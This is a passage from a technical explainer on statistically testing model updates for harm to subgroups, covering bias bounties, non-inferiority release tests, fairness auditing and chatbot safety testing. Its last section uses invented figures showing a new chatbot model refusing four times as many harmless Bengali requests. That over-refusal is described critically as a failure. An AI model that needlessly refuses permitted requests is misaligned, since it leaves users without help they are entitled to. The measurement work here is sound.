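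Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest paying entrants in proportion to μ(g) × Δ. This caps the total payout, because payments are proportional to the fall in the model's average loss, and that loss cannot go below zero. It also gives entrants little reason to look at small groups. Kucenko and colleagues report that the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, criticized Twitter's contest for the same reason, because harms that affected more users earned more points.

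### One update, and why there cannot be many

Globus-Harris and colleagues call the installation step ListUpdate:

new(x) = h(x) if g(x) = 1, and new(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 0

Nothing changes outside the group. The average loss of any model is its loss inside g, weighted by μ(g), plus its loss outside g, weighted by 1 − μ(g). The second part is the same for the old and new models, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

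L(f) − L(new) = μ(g) × [L(f, g) − L(h, g)] = μ(g) × Δ

If every accepted entry has μ(g) × Δ of at least ε, each update lowers the average loss by at least ε. The loss starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/ε updates. In practice the developer can only estimate the gain, and the true gain of an accepted entry may be as low as ε/2. The limit is then 2/ε, or 40 updates at ε = 0.05.

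After several updates, the model is a "decision list", a series of group membership tests, each paired with a model and checked from newest to oldest. Each input goes to the model paired with the first test it passes, or to the original model if it passes none. When nobody can find another acceptable entry, either the model is close to Bayes optimal or no entrant can show that it isn't. The strength of this evidence for the model depends on how many people searched and how thoroughly.

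Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, independently discovered the same algorithm and named it Prepend, because each new test goes at the front of the list. They use it to train a model from a fixed list of groups and set of candidate models. A program finds the group and candidate with the largest gain beyond the group's allowed margin, prepends the pair, and repeats until no such pair remains. Every listed group then has a loss within its margin of the best candidate's on the same data. If the old model is one of the candidates, no listed group can end up with a much higher loss than before. A group can still get worse during the run, which matters in a bounty because the developer releases every intermediate version.

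### When groups overlap

Groups that never overlap cause no difficulty because the developer can fit and use a separate model for each, as Hsu (2023) points out in *Algorithms for multi-group learning*. When groups overlap, an update that helps one can undo an earlier gain for another. The table shows how two updates and a repair affect 1,000 people. Groups A and B have 500 members each, and 200 people belong to both.

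| Membership | People | Errors, original model | After the update for A | After the update for B | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 300 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A and B | 200 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| B only | 300 | 90 | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 200 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 185 | 125 |

The first update cuts group A's error rate from 30% to 10%. The second is a valid submission for group B. It cuts B's error rate from 22% to 19%, and total errors fall too. But the model submitted for B does poorly on the 200 people who belong to both groups, so A's error rate rises from 10% to 22%.

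The developer cannot avoid this by ranking the models in advance according to each group's size and each model's loss on it. Tosh and Hsu describe two populations in which these figures are identical. Because the right choice also depends on the overlap between the groups, any one decision list built from the two groups and two models does at least 12.5 points worse on some group than that group's best model in one of the populations.

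Globus-Harris and colleagues instead check for damage after each update and repair it. The procedure pairs every listed group with every earlier version of the model and treats each pair as if an outsider had submitted it. In the example, the error rate on group A is 12 points lower under the version from after the first update than under the current one. Since A has prevalence 0.5, the pair's value is 0.06, well above the threshold at ε = 0.01. The procedure therefore adds a "repair node" at the top of the list, which sends everyone in A to the earlier version. A's error rate returns to 10%, and B's falls to 7% because the earlier version also makes fewer errors on people who are in both groups.

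The repair should restore the version that had the lowest error on A. Resubmitting the model that first helped A would not always do this, because updates for other groups may have since reduced A's error further.

An earlier version may be a long decision list, but the developer does not have to copy it. Every earlier version is the lower part of the current list, so the repair node only needs a pointer to where that part begins. Globus-Harris and colleagues call the result a pointer decision list.

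A repair for one group can also harm another, so the procedure checks again after each repair. The process must eventually stop, because each repair has to pass the same threshold as other entries, lowers the average loss, and counts towards the limit of 2/ε.

### The guarantee for listed groups

A group joins the list when the developer accepts an entry for it. Theorem 14 of the bias-bounty paper states that, with high probability, every version f_t of the model satisfies the following for every group g then on the list:

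L(f_t, g) ≤ min over earlier versions f_ℓ of L(f_ℓ, g) + ε/μ(g)

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some earlier version f_ℓ had an error on g that was lower than the current version's by more than ε/μ(g). Then the pair (g, f_ℓ) would have a value above ε. The procedure tries every such pair and, with enough held-out data, very probably accepts any pair with a value that high, so the current version would already contain the repair.

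Each new version is compared with the best of all earlier versions, so small losses cannot accumulate over a long series of updates. Because the earlier versions include those from before the group was listed, a group whose error rose unnoticed can recover most of the loss once someone submits an acceptable entry for it.

The guarantee needs a large held-out set because every entry is checked on the same examples. An entrant who sees enough results can learn which guesses happened to suit those examples and combine them into an entry that passes the check but does nothing for the wider population. Globus-Harris and colleagues limit what entrants can learn by telling them only whether each entry passed, and at most 2/ε entries can pass. A million yes/no answers could form about 10^301,030 sequences, but only about 10^192 if no more than 40 of the answers are "yes". The held-out set must be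 large enough to give accurate estimates whichever sequence occurs, and the number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of sequences.

For U entries and a failure probability δ, the theorem asks for this many held-out examples:

n ≥ 65 × ln(2(U + 8/ε³)/δ) / ε³

The 8/ε³ allows for repairs that the procedure proposes itself. The table applies the formula to 1,000 entries with a 5% failure probability.

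| ε | Most updates possible | Tolerance, group with 50% prevalence | Tolerance, group with 5% prevalence | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 10 points | 100 points | 7.7 million |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2 points | 20 points | 1.3 billion |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.2 points | 2 points | 1.7 trillion |

At ε = 0.05, the tolerance for a group with 5% prevalence is 0.05/0.05 = 1. No loss can exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing, yet it still requires 7.7 million held-out examples. A two-point tolerance for the same group would require more labelled examples than almost any developer could collect.

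Extra entries add comparatively little to the requirement. At ε = 0.05, going from 1,000 entries to a million raises it from 7.7 million to 9.1 million.

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but far fewer may be enough. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that adding random noise to the checks would cut the number by a factor of √(1/ε), or about 4.5 at ε = 0.05. Most of the examples are needed because entrants can react to earlier results. If entrants had to choose all 1,000 entries in advance, the same calculation without repairs would give about 136,000 examples.

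Tosh and Hsu give a second training algorithm that needs less data than Prepend. If the smallest group makes up 5% of the population and the margin is five points, it needs about 400 times fewer examples, ignoring constant factors. But its predictor is much more complicated, since it picks at random from a large collection of earlier predictors for each input. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) has since given the tightest known upper bounds on the data this kind of training needs. Its sharpest results assume that some candidate model is perfect on each group, which is rarely true of a deployed system.

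### Replacing the whole model

The same procedure also handles full retraining, because "everyone" is also a group. The developer submits the retrained model for all inputs, and the repairs restore the old model wherever it was better.

In the earlier example, retraining raised accuracy from 80% to 85% for a group with 90% of users and lowered it from 80% to 70% for a group with the other 10%. The developer first adds the small group to the list by hand, with an entry that sends it to the old model. This entry changes no predictions, so it needs no check. The developer then submits the retrained model for everyone. Average loss falls by 0.035, which passes the threshold of 0.0075 at ε = 0.01. Next, the procedure compares the two models on the small group and finds that the old one is ten points more accurate. Weighted by the group's share of users, that gain is 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01, which also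 passes, so a repair node sends the small group back to the old model.

The large group gets 85% accuracy and the small one 80%. The average is 84.5%, a point higher than if the developer had released the retrained model alone. Protecting the group does not reduce accuracy here, because the developer is no longer choosing a single model for everyone.

The outcome depends heavily on the choice of ε. If the small group had lost seven points, the pair's value would have been 0.007 and the procedure would not have corrected the loss. At ε = 0.05 the threshold is 0.0375, so the developer would have rejected the retrained model at the outset.

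With one retrained model and one listed group, the developer can choose both checks before looking at the data. At ε = 0.01, the same calculation then requires about 1.4 million examples instead of 1.3 billion. Directly testing one finished candidate on each group can require far fewer.

### Experiments on census data

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the procedure on US census records from four states, with a different prediction task in each. The task in Oregon was to predict income. They began with a deliberately crude model that based each prediction on a single question about the person. They then submitted 11 demographic groups one at a time, each with a decision tree trained only on that group's members. They used 80% of each state's records for training and 20% for checking the entries.

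Once a group was on the list, its error on the held-out records did not rise. But the procedure used the same 20% of records to decide which updates and repairs to accept, which enforced this result and makes it weaker evidence than it seems. The held-out sets were also much too small for the theorem to apply. The largest, New York's, had about 39,000 people.

Repairs were common, so the overlap problem matters in practice. In the New York employment task, some repairs for Black people, Native Americans and people of "some other race" pointed to the version of the model that followed the update for older people, rather than to the tree trained on the group being repaired. That version was more accurate for all three groups.

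The procedure did not protect groups from rising error before they were on the list. In Oregon, 552 of the 21,918 people were in a category that combined Native Americans, Native Alaskans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Error for this group rose markedly in the two rounds when the procedure accepted new models for young and middle-aged people, before anyone had submitted an entry for the group. Other unlisted groups mostly improved along with the average, which Globus-Harris and colleagues attribute to those groups' high initial error rates.

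The order of the entries also affected the results. When Globus-Harris and colleagues submitted the New York groups in a different order, the procedure rejected the entries for men and women that it had previously accepted, and accepted four that it had previously rejected. The final overall error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points. They describe the group results as similar too, but the error rate differed between the two orders by 6.5 points for Black people and 4.5 points for middle-aged people. The theorem applies only to changes in a group's error within one run, so a group may still end up with a higher error than it would have had under a different order.

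The researchers also tried a program that searches for groups by itself. For each input, it can predict 0, predict 1 or defer to the current model. Fixing a wrong prediction scores 1, breaking a correct one scores −1 and deferring scores 0, so the program looks for the set of inputs where fixes most outnumber breaks. Across 13 states, it usually found nothing more to fix after two to five rounds. Error on the 11 demographic groups was on average 1.8 points higher than when the researchers submitted those groups one by one, though it was lower on five of them.

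### Two trials with students

In 2022, 83 students in 36 teams tried the method on census data. One of the most successful teams made 15 accepted updates. The first two, separate models for men and women, cut the overall error rate from 28.0% to 17.0%. The other 13 lowered it only to 16.7%. One of them cut the error rate for estate agents from 31.5% to 29.1%, but estate agents were 0.8% of the data, so the overall rate fell by about 0.02 percentage points. At ε = 0.05, only the first two updates would have passed. Some of the later gains may have been luck, because the students could see held-out errors for every attempt.

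*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger competition held in 2023. For just over a month, 139 students in about 45 teams tried to improve a shared model that predicted people's incomes in the southern United States. Of the 485,906 records, 70% were for training, 15% for checking entries and 15% for a final test that did not affect which entries were accepted. Each team also built its own model using only its own entries.

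The teams submitted 6,914 entries, including 3,137 from one team that had automated the process. Only 20 entries, from 11 teams, became part of the shared model, and one team supplied the first seven. On the final test, the shared model had an error score of 17,010.49, about 0.01% lower than the best single team's score of 17,012.32. Some groups' errors changed much more than the average did.

The competition is also the closest thing to a test of the method on full retraining. Several of the later accepted entries replaced the shared model for everyone. Each lowered the average error but triggered repairs because at least one listed group had a higher error than under an earlier version.

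The guarantee largely held on the final test data, which were separate and so give a fairer check than the earlier experiments. The exceptions were a slight change for a group with less than 1% of the records and a clearer failure for one with less than 0.1%, or fewer than about 73 people in the test set. The last update added the smaller group to the list, and the entry meant to help it seems to have raised its error on new data.

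The organisers ran into several practical problems:

- The automated team's entries created a long queue that held up everyone else's, so Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend a daily limit.
- The acceptance threshold was hard to set. When they re-ran the competition with a higher one, the final model was less accurate, and with a lower one it overfitted the checking data.
- Entries are programs that the organiser has to run, so a malicious entrant could submit harmful code. The security checks also turned away honest entries built with the wrong software versions.
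- The organisers told every team how much each accepted entry had reduced the error on the checking data, which reveals more than the yes/no answers that the theorem assumes.

Finding good groups was also difficult. The checks accepted 25.8% of the entries students designed by hand and 13.6% of the automated ones. Many students chose groups that earn less because of discrimination, but a disadvantaged group doesn't necessarily have a high error rate, because a model can predict low incomes accurately. Twenty-two teams submitted 95 entries that used the census question on hearing loss. All 95 selected people without hearing loss, so none would have added the people who had it, about 2.3% of the data, to the list. The organisers suspect that some students misread the census coding, in which 1 means a person has the disability and 2 means they do not.

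### What the patches require

A pointer decision list runs only one predictive model for each input, though it may have to check many group memberships first. The developer still has to keep every model that an entry or repair points to ready to run, which is cheap for small decision trees and expensive for large language models. Anthropic says it retires old Claude models because the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. It has kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users, but says it can't do so for all of them because of the same cost.

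A developer who deletes an old model after a full retraining may be unable to make a later repair, even if no current repair points to that model. The guarantee compares each group with all earlier versions, so someone could later show that a group did better under the deleted model, and the developer could not send that group back to it.

The method also needs each person's group membership at the moment of prediction. A hospital may hold patients' ethnicity in a research dataset and use it to find a group that the model serves badly. If the live system does not receive that field, it cannot send those patients to the better model. Globus-Harris and colleagues assume throughout that the input identifies the group.

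Finally, the checks cover only the population the held-out data represent. If the developer sampled a group badly, the model can look good on that group in the checks but fail in use. If the data lack the features that would predict the group's outcomes, no entrant can submit a better model, and the group's error stays high with no violation to report. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that when a group's error persists despite many people's efforts to reduce it, this is a sign that the developer needs to collect better data on that group.

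## Testing a retrained model on every group before release

A bias bounty needs a very large held-out set mainly because entrants can learn from earlier results. A developer who tests one finished model once doesn't have that problem. The release test of Zhang and colleagues suits this case. Before seeing any test results, the developer writes down the groups, the score to use for each, the tolerances, and the accepted risk of releasing a harmful model. The developer trains, tunes and compares models on separate development data, then freezes one as the candidate. The candidate replaces the old model only if it passes a non-inferiority test against the old model in every group.

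If the retrained model fails the test, that attempt is over. Adjusting the model and retesting it on the same examples would bring back the bounty's problem, so a second attempt needs new data or a test designed from the start for repeated looks at the data. The examples within a group must also be independent, because the developer learns less from ten questions about one document than from ten questions about ten documents.

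### Three rules for the same results

Suppose a group's accuracy changes by d on the test examples, and the tolerance is τ. The standard error s is the typical size of the chance error in d. Zhang and colleagues compare three rules a developer might apply to these numbers. In one of their examples, the group has truly lost 20 points of accuracy, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The last column shows how often the model would pass each rule in this example.

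| Rule | Release if | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | d ≥ −τ | 7% |
| No detected harm | d + 1.645s ≥ −τ | 56% |
| Non-inferiority | d − 1.645s ≥ −τ | 0.08% |

Under "no detected harm", the developer blocks a model only when the data show convincingly that it breaches the tolerance. Poor data make this rule easier to pass, because a larger standard error raises the left-hand side. A team could pass almost any model by testing it on a handful of examples per group. The non-inferiority rule reverses the burden of proof. The developer releases the model only when the data show convincingly that it is within the tolerance, so poor data lead the developer to reject it.

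Drug regulators have long dealt with the same confusion. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the FDA reminds drug companies that failing to reject a hypothesis does not make it true, since the trial may have been too small.

The point-estimate rule ignores uncertainty, so a group whose true loss is exactly at the tolerance passes about half the time, however much data the developer collects. The rule is still used in the release gate of *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a project that repeatedly retrains a small language model. The gate uses a statistical test to check whether the new model has improved, but to check whether it has kept its earlier abilities, the gate only requires that measured accuracy on each earlier test suite fall by no more than five points. On a suite of 100 items, a model that had truly lost eight points and disagreed with the old one on 10% of items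 would pass about a fifth of the time.

### A harmful model and 32 groups

Zhang and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation where they knew how much each group's score had really changed. One group had truly lost 0.022, slightly more than the tolerance of 0.02, and all the others had gained 0.08. Each group had 512 test examples, each of which changed the score by either +0.2 or −0.2. The table shows how often each rule released this harmful model in 20,000 trials.

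| Rule | 1 group | 8 groups | 32 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Exact non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The exact test counts how many of a group's 512 examples improved. If the group were at its tolerance, 45% of its examples would improve on average. The group passes only if a group at its tolerance would have that many or more improved examples at most 5% of the time.

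The "no detected harm" rule does worse as the number of groups grows because the developer corrects for multiple tests. Testing 32 groups creates 32 chances of a false alarm, so the developer tests each group at a significance level of 5%/32 instead of 5%. This stricter threshold protects good models from false alarms, but it also makes real harm harder to detect.

The 99.7% figure depends on how small the breach was. If the harmed group had lost 0.05 instead of 0.022, a normal approximation suggests that the model would still have passed the "no detected harm" rule about a third of the time. That is a high rate for a loss of two and a half times the tolerance. The model would almost never have passed the exact test.

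The exact test also blocks good models. When every group had truly gained 0.01, the test passed the model in 96% of trials with one group but in only 24% with 32, because one group failing by chance is enough to block a release. With 2,048 examples per group, it passed the model in essentially every trial.

### Why extra groups need no correction

The developer can test 32 groups at the 5% level each and still have at most a 5% risk of releasing a harmful candidate, because it releases the candidate only if every group passes. If the candidate is harmful, at least one group has lost more than its tolerance. A valid test passes that group with probability at most 5%, so the probability that all 32 groups pass is also at most 5%. If the candidate is not harmful, neither releasing it nor keeping the old model is an error.

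Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The argument works for any number of groups and doesn't require them to be independent, so they may overlap.

The usual correction for multiple tests is for the opposite case, where one success is enough. In an FDA example, a trial tests a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success. If success on any one outcome counted as proof that the drug works, the chance of a false conclusion would be about 22%. Requiring success on all ten would make a false conclusion less likely than requiring it on one.

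A developer who wants a separate verdict for each group does need to correct for multiple testing. Balachandran (*Pay Only for Disagreement*, 2026) tests each of K groups separately and divides the allowed 5% error probability by K, so that all the verdicts are correct at once with 95% probability. In 72 trials with eight groups each, this method caught 89% of the groups that Balachandran had deliberately harmed and raised three false alarms. Separate verdicts are useful when the developer can release the new model to some groups and keep the old one for the rest. This is straightforward only if the groups don't overlap, because otherwise an update for one group can harm another.

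### Why extra candidates do need one

Testing many candidates on the same data raises the risk of releasing a harmful model if a single pass is enough for release. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the tolerance. Testing each at the 5% level and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Each candidate had roughly a 3.6% chance of passing, so the chance that all 100 failed was 0.964^100, which is under 3%.

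One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of candidates, so that each of the 100 must pass every group at the 0.05% level. This cut harmful releases to 3.0%. The developer can also fix an order in advance, test each candidate at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. A harmful candidate can then become eligible only if the first harmful one passes, which has at most a 5% chance. The least demanding option is usually to search the development data as much as the developer likes, choose one candidate, and use the test data once.

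This problem is common even when developers check only the average score. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied a rule that accepts any update with a higher average validation score, when the same validation data was also used to choose the update. Across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates performed the same as or worse than the old model on separate test data. Among updates that had appeared to gain half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

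Sunaryono's alternative divides the existing labelled data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them, tests it on the third, and repeats this with the parts' roles rotated. It accepts an update only if a lower bound on the pooled gain exceeds a set margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less in every collection, without any new labels. But the method then chooses the final model again using all three parts, so the evidence applies to the selection procedure rather than to the final model. It also tests only the average gain, so it could accept an update that harms a small group.

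### How many examples each group needs

Suppose a developer has 32 groups, a tolerance of five points, and a 5% limit on the risk of a harmful release. The new model's true accuracy equals the old model's in every group, and the developer wants the new model to have an 80% chance of passing the test.

Zhang and colleagues give a number of examples per group that is always enough, whatever the scores look like:

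n ≥ W²/(2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

Here α is the 5% risk, K is the number of groups, and β is the 20% chance of wrongly keeping the old model. γ is the gap between the group's true change and its limit, which is 0.05 in this case. W is the width of the range of possible score differences. If each answer scores 0 or 1, the difference runs from −1 to +1, so W is 2. The first factor is then 800 and the second about 15.9, which gives about 12,700 examples per group.

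A normal approximation gives a much smaller number if the two models usually agree. Suppose they disagree on 10% of cases, with the new model right in half of those and the old model right in the other half. The difference is then +1 on 5% of examples, −1 on 5% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.10. Limiting the total chance of a wrong refusal to 20% allows each of the 32 groups about a 0.6% chance of failing, which corresponds to 2.50 standard errors. The test itself demands 1.645 standard errors. Together they must fit inside the five points:

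n = 0.10 × (1.645 + 2.50)² / 0.05² ≈ 690

The general bound is about 18 times larger. A factor of ten comes from the variance, because the bound has to hold for any pair of models, including two that disagree on every example, where the variance would be 1 instead of 0.10. The remaining factor of about 1.85 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability of a large chance error for every possible distribution of scores and so overstates it for most of them.

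The same normal approximation shows what the number of groups and candidates costs.

| What the developer requires | Examples per group |
|---|---|
| One group passes | 250 |
| All 32 groups pass | 690 |
| All 32 groups pass, each with a separate verdict at 5%/32 | 1,190 |
| All 32 groups pass, for one of 100 candidates tested at 5%/100 | 1,340 |

Sample size also depends heavily on how close a group is to its limit. If the tolerance is five points and a group has truly lost four, the developer would need about 25 times as many examples to show that the group is within the tolerance as for a group that has lost none.

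Both calculations assume that the developer tests the two models on the same examples. If each model were 80% accurate and the developer tested them on separate samples, the variances would add up to 0.32 instead of 0.10, and each model would need about 2,200 examples per group.

A group can pass the test and still be harmed. With 690 examples and 69 disagreements, suppose the new model fixes 25 old mistakes and makes 44 new ones. The group has lost 2.8 points on the test examples, and the lower limit is a loss of 4.7 points, so it passes with a tolerance of five points. Yet a split of 44 to 25 is fairly strong evidence that the group has got worse. Passing shows only that the loss is probably under five points, so the developer should set the tolerance at a loss they would be willing to defend to the people in the group.

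### A test that could not be passed

Zhang and colleagues also tried the whole procedure on real models, small neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They treated each of the ten digits as a group and set a tolerance of three points. To create an update that damaged some groups, they continued training on the digits 0 to 4 only, which lowered overall accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. They then mixed the old and new models' weights in various proportions and used development data to pick the most promising mixture. The mixtures were about as accurate overall as the old model. In a follow-up, they continued training on all ten digits, and accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.9%.

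They repeated each version five times, and all ten runs ended with the old model still in place. The test set was too small for any candidate to pass. Each digit had about 36 test images, and at that size the general bound subtracts about 41 points from the observed change. A candidate would have needed to improve on a digit by about 38 points to pass, which is impossible when the old model is already right more than 90% of the time.

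A sharper test would not have helped, because 36 images of a digit are too few. Even if the two models had agreed on all 36, the evidence would have been weak, since a new model that broke 3% of the old model's correct answers would still show no disagreements on 36 random images about a third of the time. Ruling out a three-point loss with 95% confidence takes at least 99 images without a single disagreement.

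The normal approximation is also unreliable for the 36 images. With no disagreements in the sample, the estimated variance and standard error are both zero, so the group passes with apparent certainty. The 690 figure is therefore useful for planning, but a developer who wants the 5% limit to hold needs a test that is valid at the actual sample size. The problem is more serious for rare failures, such as dangerous answers from a chatbot.

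### Labelling only the disagreements

Labeling test examples is often harder than collecting them. When two classifiers give the same answer on an example, they are both right or both wrong, so their scores on it are equal and it doesn't need a label. Only the examples on which they disagree would need labels, about 69 of the 690 above.

Balachandran builds a test on this fact. The developer runs both models on unlabelled inputs and tracks how often they disagree. If the disagreement rate is below the tolerance, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than the tolerance, so the update passes without labels. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements. Like the normal approximation, the test adapts to the observed variance, but its error limit holds at any sample size. The choice of which disagreements to label must not depend on the outcome. If the developer labels cases because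 users complained about them, the sample will contain too many failures and the guarantee will no longer hold.

With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the harmless updates in Balachandran's experiments passed with no labels. Among the harmless updates where the old and new models disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the median number of labels needed was 327, compared with 2,906 when every sampled input was labelled. But most of these updates retrained only the last layer of a model, and the old and new versions often agreed on nearly everything. Yan and colleagues found that changing only the starting weights can alter about a tenth of a model's answers, so full retraining will usually require labels. The method also doesn't cover free-text answers, since two chatbots rarely produce identical text.

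*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a second language model as a judge to estimate, for every prompt, the probability that only the new model is right, that only the old one is, or that neither of these is true. People then label prompts one at a time until the evidence shows that the update has improved accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by less than the tolerance.

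A standard test designed for 690 examples has a 5% error rate if the developer checks the result once, but a higher one if they check after every label and stop at the first pass. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. The developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before seeing each label, bets some of it against the hypothesis being tested, for example that accuracy has fallen by more than the tolerance. If that hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every label and stop once the money reaches 20 units, while keeping the error rate at or below 5%.

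Zhou and colleagues found that a standard method, which spends labels mostly on prompts where the judge is unsure, needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The method rarely checks prompts on which the judge is confident, so each one it does check has to represent many others, and a single surprise could lose all the money. The bets must therefore stay small, and evidence builds up slowly. Zhou and colleagues' own method checks a prompt more often when the judge's error could be large, even if an error is unlikely.

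Their test covers average accuracy on a pool of prompts. A developer could run it separately for each group and release the model only when the test has ruled out a loss beyond the group's tolerance in every case. The intersection-union argument still applies, because a harmed group has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, whenever the labelling stops.

### From a short list to a large family of groups

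The intersection-union argument holds for any number of groups, so a developer could require every combination of age, region, language and topic to pass. But some combinations would contain only three test examples and could never pass, so the developer would always keep the old model. When there are many groups, it is more useful to identify those for which the data are sufficient to show that the new model is no worse.

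Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, answer this with confidence bounds that hold for all groups in a family at once. They study the gap between a group's average score and a target. To compare two models, take the new model's loss minus the old model's as the score and zero as the target. The upper bound on how much worse group G has become then has the form

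U(G) = d(G) + k × s/√n(G)

where d(G) is the observed rise in the group's loss, n(G) is the number of test examples in the group, and s is the standard deviation of the differences over the whole test set. For a single group chosen in advance, k would be 1.645. For a family it has to be larger, because the group with the most misleading sample could be any of them.

Cherian and Candès find k with the bootstrap, a method that imitates collecting new data. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. They compute how far each group's average moves, scale the movements so that small groups don't dominate, and record the largest. After repeating this several hundred times, they set k so that the bound would have covered the largest movement in 95% of the samples. The averages of groups that share most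 of their members move together, so adding a near-duplicate group barely changes k. Dividing the 5% by the number of groups would ignore this overlap and give wider bounds.

Suppose there are 20,000 test examples, the models disagree on 10% of them, and k is 3. A group with 5% of the examples has a margin of three points above its observed change, compared with 1.6 points if it were the only group. A group with 1% has a margin of 6.7 points. The auditor chooses a minimum share, below which the scaling changes to keep the bootstrap stable, and halving a group's size then quadruples the margin. With the minimum at 1%, a group with 0.5% of the examples would have a margin of 27 points.

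The family of groups may even be infinite, provided it has a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many points the family can split in every possible way. Groups defined by ranges of age and income meet this condition, but the family of all possible sets of people does not. Because the bounds hold for every group in the family at once, an auditor can pick out whichever groups seem worrying after seeing the results and still rely on their bounds.

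The theorem shows that the error rate approaches the chosen level as the test set grows, which is a weaker guarantee than an exact test gives. In one simulation with a target of 90%, all the bounds held at once in 81% of trials with 200 examples and 88% with 1,600. A developer with a small test set can therefore expect an error rate above the chosen level.

### Certifying and flagging

Cherian and Candès distinguish two claims that an auditor might make about a group. The auditor certifies the group by claiming that its loss is within the tolerance, or flags it by claiming that its loss exceeds the tolerance. Cherian and Candès control false certificates and false flags differently, because a false certificate leaves people exposed to a worse model, whereas a false flag leads to an unnecessary investigation.

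When issuing certificates, the auditor limits the probability that even one certificate in the family is false. Using the bounds above, the auditor certifies every group whose U(G) is below the tolerance. When raising flags, the auditor limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. If that rate is limited to 10%, an auditor who raises 50 flags should expect about five or fewer to be wrong. This weaker standard lets the auditor find more of the harmed groups.

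The flagging method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each of m groups, it computes a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed if the group were exactly at its tolerance. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 10% × k/m, and flags the groups with the k smallest p-values.

Cherian and Candès prove that this works in large samples if the groups don't overlap or the score is always 0 or 1. The difference between two models' scores can be −1, 0 or 1, so the proof doesn't cover this test when groups overlap. They expect the procedure to work more generally, and in their experiments with scores the proof doesn't cover, the share of false flags was well below the limit. A developer who wants the proof to apply to overlapping groups could flag them by their rate of negative flips,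 since each example's score is then 0 or 1, but a group can have many negative flips and still improve overall.

They applied both methods to records on 6,781 defendants from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The audit flagged young African-American defendants, and nearly every group of defendants under 25, for having a rate of false "high risk" labels at least five points above average. On a different measure, they certified with 90% confidence that African-American defendants labelled high risk were at least 1.87 points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label. These results compare groups under one model, but the same calculation can compare one group under two models.

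Many groups in a large family will be neither certified nor flagged, because there is too little data to support either claim. Releasing a model because no group has been flagged repeats, across many groups, the mistake of treating "no detected harm" as "no harm". A developer can instead set a minimum group size in advance, release the model only if every group above that size has a certificate, and use the flags to decide what to fix before the next attempt.

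## Applying the test to language-model safety

A release test requires a score for every test example, so for safety testing, the developer scores each chatbot response together with its prompt and any earlier turns of the conversation. The score is 1 if the response is a safety failure and 0 if it isn't, so a group's loss is its failure rate.

Groups are still functions of the input. They could be defined by the prompt's language or dialect, an age the user states, signs of distress, or a subject such as medicine or chemistry. Software can identify most languages reliably. Distress is harder to identify because many people in trouble only hint at it.

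A chatbot can give harmful help, such as encouraging a person in crisis to hurt themselves, or make the opposite mistake and refuse a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a painkiller. Testing for only one of these failures can mislead a developer. The table uses invented data for a group of users who write in Bengali, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

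| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests it helps with | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless requests it refuses | 50 | 200 |

The new model easily passes a test for harmful answers, but so would a model that refused everything, and Bengali speakers now get four times as many needless refusals. A combined score can't settle which model is better, because it depends on how the two failures are weighted. If one harmful answer counts as much as ten needless refusals, the old and new models both score 250. With any higher weight on harmful answers, the new model looks better.

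The developer therefore needs two tests per group, each with its own prompts and tolerance. Like extra groups, the extra tests need no correction to the 5% limit, but they make a good model more likely to fail by chance.

Multicalibration applies only to the parts of a chatbot system that output probabilities. Alongside the chatbot, many developers run a safety classifier that estimates the probability that a prompt or response is harmful. Some also attach a confidence score to each answer. The model that writes the text needs the group-by-group comparison instead. Retraining that model can also affect the classifier, which may no longer be calibrated if it was calibrated on the old model's responses and the new model writes differently.

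### Safety classifiers

Safety classifiers are often poorly calibrated even on average. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares 13 of them on seven test sets, some made up of harmless prompts. The average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency ranged from 8.75 percentage points, for the classifier that the paper introduces, to 25.77.

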